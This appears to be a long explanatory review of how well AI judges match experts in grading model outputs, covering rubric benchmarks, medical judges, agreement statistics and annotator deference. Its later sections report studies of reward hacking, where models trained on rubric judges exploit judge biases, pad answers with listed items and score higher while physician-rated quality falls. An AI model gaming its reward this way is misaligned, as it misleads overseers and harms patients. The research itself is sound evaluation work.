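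AI judges using expert-written rubrics agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another in PRBench, but probably not in ProfBench. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, who had 0.59 with one another. In ProfBench, experts who marked the same answers had a kappa of 0.91, and the judge closest to them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 0.79. A macro F1 of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.60 in PRBench, so Gemini probably fell well short of the experts' agreement in ProfBench. Its macro F1 was 0.87 in physics and 0.70 in chemistry.

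Unlike those two benchmarks, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write the criteria as well as people do. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers to questions about coding, science, safety and everyday matters. The judges had to pick the answer that people preferred, either without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with one written by human annotators who had seen only the question. The table shows three of the seven models tested.

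| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven models were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%.

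Five methods of generating rubrics with models recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones. In a separate comparison, 13.7% of the models' criteria were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human criteria.

In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human annotators noticed this, and their rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%.

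The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This helps explain why judges without a rubric did little better than guessing, or even did worse than guessing. The questions were also general, so the result may not carry over to medicine or law.

Google's drafts seldom left out anything the reviewers wanted, whereas RubricBench's left out about half the human criteria or more. A likely reason is that Gemini was given the correct fix at Google, while the models in RubricBench were given only the question. This fits the experiments on omissions, where a model-written checklist helped when the model could take the facts from a transcript. Yang and colleagues note that researchers who train models on rubrics often assume that a rubric generated from a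 reference answer is about as informative as an expert's. The evidence for this assumption comes from fields with unusually clear-cut reference answers. Bugs with known fixes also have fairly clear-cut answers, unlike negotiating strategies.

Models also seem to do poorly at expanding criteria that people have written. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 2,593 criteria for AI research assistants, found that adding concrete examples improved results but having a language model elaborate the criteria made them worse, according to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026). When the latter study had rubrics clarified without any human labels, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people. Removing something was safer, as it was at Google. A method the study cites deletes criteria on which judges disagree, and this did raise agreement with the human labels in JudgmentBench.

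### Knowing how to apply a criterion

A written criterion may not specify how strictly to apply it. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges and human experts decided whether research plans met rubric items. When the experts said a plan failed an item, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they agreed less often when the experts said a plan met one. The paper suggests that the experts gave credit for partly meeting an item and the judges did not. If so, the rubric did not convey the experts' sense of how much was enough.

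Criteria also differ in importance. One of RubricBench's human rubrics required an answer to name a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL) and to use screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues call this a failure to treat an essential requirement as binding. FrontierCode avoids this problem by giving zero to any patch that fails a blocker.

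In JudgmentBench, the lawyers' rubrics subtracted points for irrelevant material and invented facts. GPT-5.4 gave better documents more positive points, but its deductions cancelled much of the difference. When Yang and colleagues ignored the deductions, GPT-5.4's scores matched the intended order of quality much better, while the lawyers' scores barely changed. Perhaps the lawyers were better at judging when a fault deserved a penalty, although GPT-5.4 could also have found real faults that they overlooked.

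GPT-5.4 agreed more with the lawyers when neither used a rubric. Its ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.375 with theirs when both compared documents in pairs, and 0.200 when both used the rubric. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.611 and 0.242. One explanation is that the lawyers' rubrics left out much of what they respond to when comparing documents. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, disputes the study's design. Yang and colleagues had made each document better or worse in every respect at once, but real answers differ in which issues they cover, which a rubric records well. Nobody had tested the rubrics on graded answers beforehand either.

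### Criteria that appear during grading

Experts may be unable to write a complete rubric in advance because they discover some criteria only while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They watched nine language model practitioners use a tool for building automated graders. The task was to check a model that extracted entities, such as company names, from tweets. Participants approved or edited criteria suggested by GPT-4 and marked outputs as good or bad. The tool then looked for graders that matched those marks.

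Some participants wanted to add criteria after seeing errors they had not expected, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants started with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output they wanted the rule to apply only to most entities. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," when unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike".

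One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. A judge trained on those labels would learn a standard the participant had already given up.

Drift can mean that an expert has put tacit knowledge into words, as seems to happen when they add a criterion for an error they hadn't foreseen. It can also mean that the expert has got used to poor work, which seems more likely when they relax "all" to "most" because the model often fails. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt by reporting that some themes became less common in people's criteria after they had seen outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention.

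Shankar and colleagues' participants were not physicians or lawyers, and each used the tool only briefly. But the researchers point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they see more students' mistakes. *ValiAssist* (2026) reports criteria drift among programming instructors checking feedback written by a model. Showing the system what they wanted on actual examples helped these instructors express criteria they had not stated beforehand.

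Rubrics written in advance can still be useful despite drift. RubricBench's annotators wrote theirs without seeing the answers, and most models that used them as judges were right more than 80% of the time. Still, a rubric may need revision whenever a new model makes new kinds of mistakes. Shi and colleagues plan to let reviewers try a rubric on a varied set of patches before approving it, which would reveal some of the drift early.

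### Training a judge on physicians' scores

Training a judge on experts' labels avoids the need to state criteria. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) combined physicians' scores from seven studies into a benchmark called GRAND-ROUNDS. It holds 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 responses from clinicians and AI models. They then trained a judge, PrecepTron, on a small part of the benchmark.

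PrecepTron is based on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that a hospital can run on its own hardware. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They trained a separate set for each rubric. They trained the judge to produce the physicians' score from a response and the rubric, without giving it the physicians' reasons.

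The training set for each task covered between two and 46 patient cases, though each case could have many responses. For the diagnostic reasoning task, two training cases supplied 93 scored responses. Most responses had high scores, so a model could have done well by always predicting a high score. To discourage this, the researchers repeated the examples with low and middling scores up to five times each.

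The table shows how often each judge's score was close to the physicians' on cases outside the training set. "Close" means within one point on the five-point scales used for the first and last tasks, and within 10% of the maximum score for the others. The second column shows the best result among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which received the rubric but no training.

| Task | Best frontier judge | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
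|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 87% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 68% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 84% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 82% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 91% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

No frontier judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. Training raised Qwen3-32B's agreement by 4 to 15 points, enough to match or exceed the physicians on three tasks.

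Some of these agreement rates are easy to achieve. Diagnoses are scored 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so a judge that always gave 4 would count as close whenever the physicians gave 3, 4 or 5. Weighted kappa is harder to raise this way, and on the emergency cases it fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after training. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 on those cases without training. On treatment decisions, PrecepTron's kappa was 0.78 and Claude's was 0.88. PrecepTron's clearest gain was in diagnostic reasoning, where kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.80, which untrained Gemini also reached.

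Buckley and colleagues also tried putting the physicians' knowledge into the prompt. Adding five scored examples lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, the automatic method for improving prompts that had failed to make judges of clinical notes more reliable, lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Other tasks improved, but neither method helped consistently. They tested only Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model may learn more from examples in its prompt. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, relies on this approach by giving its judge expert assessments as a guide to scoring.

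### Judgment or scoring habits

PrecepTron may have learned something about good medicine, or only how generously these physicians award points. The small training sets make the second more likely, because a model can learn from 93 scores how much credit a half-complete explanation usually earns, but it can't learn much medicine from two cases.

The frontier judges' errors also look like a calibration problem. On diagnostic reasoning, the physicians gave an average of 74% of the maximum score, as did Gemini, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Yet on emergency cases, Claude gave higher scores than the physicians did. How harshly a judge scores one task is therefore a poor guide to how harshly it scores another, but a few dozen scores can correct this.

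PrecepTron may have learned to score leniently. In one published case, a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue had a fistula (an abnormal opening) between the oesophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier procedure for an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5, given only the first 20 tokens (about 16 words) of the case, suggested an overactive thyroid and two kinds of irregular heartbeat. PrecepTron gave this list a 5, the score for a list that includes the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the leniency of the physicians whose scores it learned from.

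That case came from an experiment in which GPT-5 answered after seeing only the beginning of each case. It earned at least 80% of the available points when shown just "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh" and a question about draining fluid. Buckley and colleagues think the rubrics may reward good guesses. Training a judge to reproduce the physicians' scores does nothing to correct such a weakness.

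PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. This shows that it can stand in for the original panels on cases it hasn't seen, but not that the panels were right, since it had learned their standards from other cases in the same studies.

Scoring habits can have value. If most physicians agree on how much credit to give an incomplete plan, that is a domain norm, and the frontier judges often got this credit wrong. But a panel of 11 physicians may also have norms of its own. A second panel, made up of physicians who did not contribute to the training data, could help separate these from shared norms. Training should also bring PrecepTron's scores closer to the second panel's if it learned shared norms, but most of the gain should disappear if it learned the first panel's habits. Buckley and colleagues propose using their method with different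 panels, such as specialists instead of generalists, but they have not run this test.

### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Older research suggests that a model trained on an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments that predicted them as a weighted sum of the test scores. The formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. Robyn Dawes found the same for a committee that selected graduate students. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and a formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25.

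The formula never saw the right answers, so it cannot have known more than the expert. It was more accurate because it was consistent. Suppose that each of the expert's judgments J is the formula's prediction M plus a remainder e, which reflects tiredness, distraction and so on. If e has no relation to the truth T, then

r(M, T) = r(J, T) / r(J, M)

where r is a correlation. For example, if an expert's judgments have a correlation of 0.50 with the truth and 0.80 with the formula, the formula's correlation with the truth is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

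Dawes also tried formulas whose weights were random except for whether they were positive or negative. These did about as well as the clinicians' formula and better than the committee's. The experts' precise weights therefore mattered little. Their knowledge was useful for choosing the variables and deciding whether each was a good or bad sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but poor at combining it.

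That conclusion supports having experts write the criteria and a machine add up the results. Google's engineers made mistakes that a formula would prevent. In 15 of the 34 patches on which they first disagreed, someone had overlooked a requirement stated in the rubric. But a language model is less dependable than a formula, and 10 of the judge's 25 errors also involved missing a stated requirement. Checking clinical notes fact by fact and then applying a fixed rule is closer to what Goldberg did.

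PrecepTron may also smooth out physicians' inconsistencies. It agreed with the physicians on consultation notes slightly more than they agreed with one another, as one would expect if it had learned their common standard without their random errors. But Buckley and colleagues measured its accuracy only against physicians' scores, so they can't show that it judges better than a physician. Smoothing out inconsistencies also would not remove any leniency the physicians shared.

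Goldberg's clinicians also had an easier starting point than an AI judge. The personality test had already turned each patient into scores, and both the clinicians and the formula worked from those scores. A chatbot's answer is plain text, so someone has to decide what to look for in it. If nobody codes a relevant feature, the expert's response to it ends up in the remainder e, which is then no longer just noise. Suppose a physician marks down answer A in the ibuprofen example for not mentioning the kidneys, but the rubric covers only dose, stomach upset and tone. A formula fitted to those three criteria would remove the physician's deduction as if it were an error.

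## How a loss can pass the usual checks

Suppose experts check 1,000 clinical notes. They flag 200 for a false statement and another 100 only because something important is missing. AI judge A flags the same 200 notes and passes the rest. It misses every omission but still agrees with the experts on 900 of the 1,000 notes.

Cohen's kappa doesn't expose the problem either. The experts flag 30% of the notes and the judge flags 20%, so by chance they would both flag 6% (0.3 × 0.2) and both pass 56% (0.7 × 0.8). Expected agreement is 0.62, which gives

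kappa = (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.74

Published medical studies report kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, so judge A's would look typical. A hypothetical judge B that misses a random third of the notes the experts flagged, regardless of error type, would also agree with the experts on 900 notes and have the same kappa. Counting the missed notes by error type would show the difference between the two judges.

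| What the experts found | Notes | Flagged by judge A | Flagged by judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement | 200 | 200 | about 133 |
| Only an omission | 100 | 0 | about 67 |
| Nothing wrong | 700 | 0 | 0 |

To produce this table, the experts have to record why they flagged each note, which a pass-or-fail label leaves out.

Judge A detects no omissions, so its headline kappa also depends on how many the test set contains. If only 20 notes had an omission and no other error, kappa would rise to 0.94. If there were 180 such notes and 120 with false statements, it would fall to 0.48. The second mix is closer to what audits of AI scribes have found, where most errors were omissions.

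### How researchers test medical judges

Many published studies collect too little expert evidence to reveal such a gap. In their April 2026 review of 49 healthcare studies, Li, Akhtar and colleagues counted how many human experts each study used to validate its judge.

| Human experts | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 21 | 42.9% |
| 5 to 19 | 10 | 20.4% |
| 20 or more | 5 | 10.2% |

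Bias tests were also rare. Only one study checked whether the judge favoured longer answers, and none checked whether it distinguished minor errors from life-threatening ones. None examined whether the judge had or used information about the individual patient, such as other illnesses and medicines. A judge that isn't given the names of a patient's blood-pressure tablets can only assess whether the advice sounds right in general, which is an easier task than that of a physician who knows them.

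Larger panels would not be enough to reveal the loss. If experts record only pass or fail, judge A's kappa is 0.74 whether the panel has three experts or 300. Panel size still matters, because with only two or three physicians it's hard to tell a professional norm from one person's habit.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues also worry about studies in which the judge and the model it grades come from the same family. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges. Models with similar training data may lack the same knowledge, in which case the judge will miss the errors the other model tends to make. They call this shared ignorance and argue that agreement measures can't detect it. That claim seems too strong for studies with independent expert labels, since an expert who recognizes the error will disagree with the judge. It does apply to the 13 studies without experts, and to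 any developer who checks one AI judge against another.

Voting among several judges helps less than one might hope. If three judges each err on a share p of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² (1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.15 this is about 0.06. Li, Akhtar and colleagues then assume that errors have a correlation of 0.6, because models in one large comparison gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Their approximation for correlated errors is

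0.06 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.06) = 0.11

The vote then removes only about a quarter of the errors, at three times the cost. The 0.6 figure is a guess when applied to medicine, according to the review.

### Averages, majorities and dropped cases

Averaging over criteria can hide a loss, much as averaging over notes does. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, reports that the benchmark's rubrics have a median of 55 criteria. On a rubric of that length, a memo that leaves out the one point that decides the case loses only about 2% of the average.

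Harvey's studies found that lawyers choosing between two otherwise comprehensive answers cared a great deal about invented content. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the average as its headline score. A memo now earns credit from a judge only if it meets every criterion, and a single serious hallucination reduces its score to zero. The new score penalizes a memo much more for leaving out something the rubric lists, but leaving out something the rubric doesn't list still doesn't lower the score. The hallucination check compares the memo only with the case documents, so it doesn't cover whether the cited law is right.

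The choice of human standard can also hide a loss. A developer who checked GPT-4 against lay raters on dietetics would have seen 80% agreement, with no sign that dietitians agreed with it less. Similarly, if a single reference answer lacks the kidney warning, a human marker and an AI judge who both rely on it will agree that an incomplete answer is complete. Even with several experts, measured agreement depends on how their judgments are combined. One judge of medical summaries matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority 51% of the time.

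Some researchers keep only the cases on which experts agree, because the others have no clear label. This can remove most of the cases in which a note omits an important fact. If three experts each notice such an omission one time in three, independently of one another, they will disagree on most of these notes. One in three is about the best that physicians managed when they reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients.

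| Experts who notice the omission | Share of these notes |
|---|---|
| All three | 1/27 (4%) |
| One or two | 18/27 (67%) |
| None | 8/27 (30%) |

Keeping only the notes on which all three experts agree discards two thirds of them. Eight out of nine of the rest are labelled "complete", so a judge that never detects an omission would agree with 89% of the labels. A majority vote would flag omissions in 26% of the notes. Counting an omission whenever any expert reports one would raise this to 70%, but would also include objections that the other two experts consider trivial. Researchers could ask all three experts to consider each objection before deciding on the label.

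### GDPval's grader and newer models

Developers check a judge on existing outputs and then use it on later ones. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, gives some idea of how much this matters. Its 1,320 tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the same occupation compared AI-made work with a human's, without labels showing which was which. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

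Each comparison gets a score of 1 if the AI's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. With H as the professional's score and A as the grader's,

agreement = average of (1 − |H − A|)

The grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, and professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. This five-point gap understates the difference, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would never be more than half a point from a professional's answer and so would get at least 50%. The grader scored 15.7 points above that floor and the professionals 20.8, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the professionals' margin.

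Agreement also varied with the model under test. It was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and lower for OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement to models' tendency to favour their own outputs. The average therefore probably overstates how well the grader would do on a new OpenAI model, the kind a developer would most like to use it on. They report agreement for each model, but a reader can't tell from that whether the grader and the professionals noticed the same faults.

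OpenAI reports that its grader could not reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python, and the agreement figures exclude them. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, so the 65.7% agreement does not measure how well the grader reproduces the judgments that should be hardest to reproduce. OpenAI also notes that the tasks are one-shot, so a model never has to build up context over several drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and "do not consider" the grader "a full substitute" for it.

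Others now run GDPval without professional graders. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses OpenAI's free grader. In the run it documents, the score was higher than the 34.6% of wins and ties on OpenAI's official leaderboard. Artificial Analysis reports its own version, GDPval-AA, separately from its main index. Three AI judges share the comparisons, and they compare models' work with other models' work, not with a professional's. Any quality that professionals' work has and every model's work lacks therefore can't affect the ranking. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes.

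The same concern about age applies to HealthBench. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to grade current models' replies, although the physicians' marks that support this judge date from 2025 or earlier. None of the 49 studies in the healthcare review tested whether a judge's performance was stable over time. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose rerunning each judge on a fixed set of cases and investigating any change in the results of more than 5%. This would catch changes in the judge, such as an unannounced update, but not new kinds of faults in the outputs, because the fixed cases contain only old ones.

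### Annotators who see the AI's answer first

A judge can also come to agree more with human labels because those labels move towards its own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who read excerpts from community discussions, including some about health and vaccines, and marked the themes in each. Five people labelled every excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions. Others saw labels suggested by a language model, which were shown as text, shown as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen.

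The workers took many of the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues evaluated the models against the assisted labels, measured performance rose significantly. The workers weren't faster with help, but in most conditions they felt more confident. They passed simple attention checks as often as before, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

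Some of the change may have been an improvement, because a suggestion can point out a theme that a tired reader missed. The experiment can't show whether it was, because it has no independent record of the right labels. It does show that labels made with a model's help are a poor test of that model, because their errors are no longer independent of the model's errors. Crowdworkers may also defer to suggestions more than physicians or lawyers would, and few such experiments have used experts.

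Even modest deference could have a large effect on a validation study. Suppose the experts in the opening example see judge A's verdicts first and, as a result, overlook half of the 100 omissions. They now flag 250 notes, agreement with judge A rises to 950 notes, and kappa rises from 0.74 to 0.86, even though judge A's verdicts haven't changed.

Some projects openly use AI this way, and for a reasonable purpose. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), the labels for clinical-trial documents are so dense that even expert reviewers overlook things. Humans and AI produced the labels together, and a separate language model then checked them. Experts reviewed the cases where that model had low confidence, plus a random sample. If the AI confidently leaves something out, an expert can notice it in the final review only if the case is in the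 random sample.

AI can also shape labels before anyone starts annotating. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on model development, recommends having a language model draft the annotation guideline, people revise it, and a model check the revision. This should make experts more consistent. But reviewers of a draft mostly delete and reword, as Google's rubrics showed. If the draft omits a criterion and the reviewers don't add it, the experts and the judge may both ignore it and agree perfectly. ProfBench's ban on language models avoids this problem but makes each task slow to write.

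### When the judge supplies the reward

A judge's blind spot distorts evaluation results and, when the judge is used in training, can also change the model. A common training method samples several answers to each question, has the judge score them, and makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If two answers differ only in the kidney warning and the judge gives them the same score, training doesn't encourage the warning. If dropping the warning leaves room for something that raises the score, training favours the answer without it. A developer who then evaluates the model with the same judge will see its scores improve.

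A judge that detects an omission may still give it little weight. *MedUPS* (2026) trains models on uncommon medical cases with a reward that gives completeness one seventh of the weight. An answer with full marks for correctness, detail and support from the evidence, but none for completeness, would earn 12 of 14 points. The researchers chose these weights in advance and did not test others.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured what such a reward encourages before any training. The reward was the usual weighted sum over a medical rubric. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

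| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | about +1 |
| Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommending a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the key advice | −0.9 |

Deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than a harmless rewording did. Mentioning something on the list raised the reward by several times that amount.

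The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on this reward. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care.

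A judge related to the one used in training also found a decline when it applied the physicians' criteria, though a smaller one, so it could detect some of the loss. The standard score didn't show the loss mainly because it left out those criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. The researchers regrouped the same criteria so that a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria was then 34.9 instead of 26.0, while making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. Adding up points evidently matters, but regrouping recovered only a third of the loss.

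Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier found a similar reversal and put more of the blame on what rubrics leave out. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one. Three leading models then checked the credit that the training judge had given. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, but this did not prevent training from steering the model towards the judge's mistakes. Among medical criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

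Most of the mistakes involved missing content. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36.0% of them, the answer supplied only part of what the criterion required. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar failure "vacuous credit" and reports that explicitly checking for the required information improved results on medical tasks.

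The stronger judge made far fewer such mistakes, with 15% to 21% of new medical credits rejected and no upward trend. But the reversal remained even with a strong judge, as judges with the rubric preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the untrained one. Completeness had improved by the rubric's standard, but factual correctness, relevance and conciseness had declined, and more accurate marking can't reward qualities that the rubric doesn't mention.

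In ordinary training, several biases act at once and are hard to tell apart. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the causal link more directly by building known biases into a judge. Models trained on the judge's scores learned to exploit those biases.

Few published experiments have experts grade the trained model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which describes the standard form of this training, evaluated its medical models on HealthBench, which an AI judge scores. *ConRub-Med* (2026) had two medical experts rate the criteria but tested the trained model only on benchmarks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger AI judge and warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also relied on AI judges and lists human studies as a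 next step.

The loss could therefore be smaller or larger than it appears. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges without rubrics compared the trained and untrained medical models. One preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%, so at least one of them is quite inaccurate, and the long answers might bother physicians less than either rate suggests. The loss could also be larger, because the scores miss any loss that no AI judge detects and no physician wrote into a criterion.

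### The case for AI judges

Supporters of AI judges first point to how long expert grading takes. In GDPval, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Experts sometimes saved time by ranking several pieces of work together, but a full evaluation could still take many hundreds of hours, and developers release new models every few months.

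Coverage is an even stronger argument for AI judges. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had 300 steps, and each step involved scoring eight answers to each of 64 questions, for a total of 153,600 answers. A physician spending one minute per answer, with no breaks, would need 2,560 hours to score a single run of a small model. The practical alternative to an AI judge in training is usually a cruder automated grader or no feedback on the task.

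AI judges can also apply a criterion more consistently than a tired or changing panel can. Their errors may matter less when a developer only wants to rank models. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on tasks with known answers. This is encouraging for overall rankings, but the same comparison can't test whether judges catch omissions that no answer key lists.

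On this view, experts should spend their limited time auditing the judge. *Metric Match* proposes a way to choose which items they label. The judge and several other models first score every item. A program then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Experts label only that subset. In tests on 15 datasets, this method estimated the judge's agreement with humans as accurately as random selection did, with 32.5% fewer expert labels. But it estimates only overall agreement, so a judge like A could pass. And if all the models ignore omissions, their scores won't lead the program to pick a subset with more omissions in it.

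A small audit can still reveal that judge A misses omissions if experts record the type of error and don't see the judge's verdicts first. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 notes would contain about ten whose only error is an omission. Judge A would miss all ten, and the developer could then be 95% confident that it detects fewer than 26% of omissions. If only 1% of the notes were like this, the sample would contain about one, and the developer would need to plant omissions or label many more notes.
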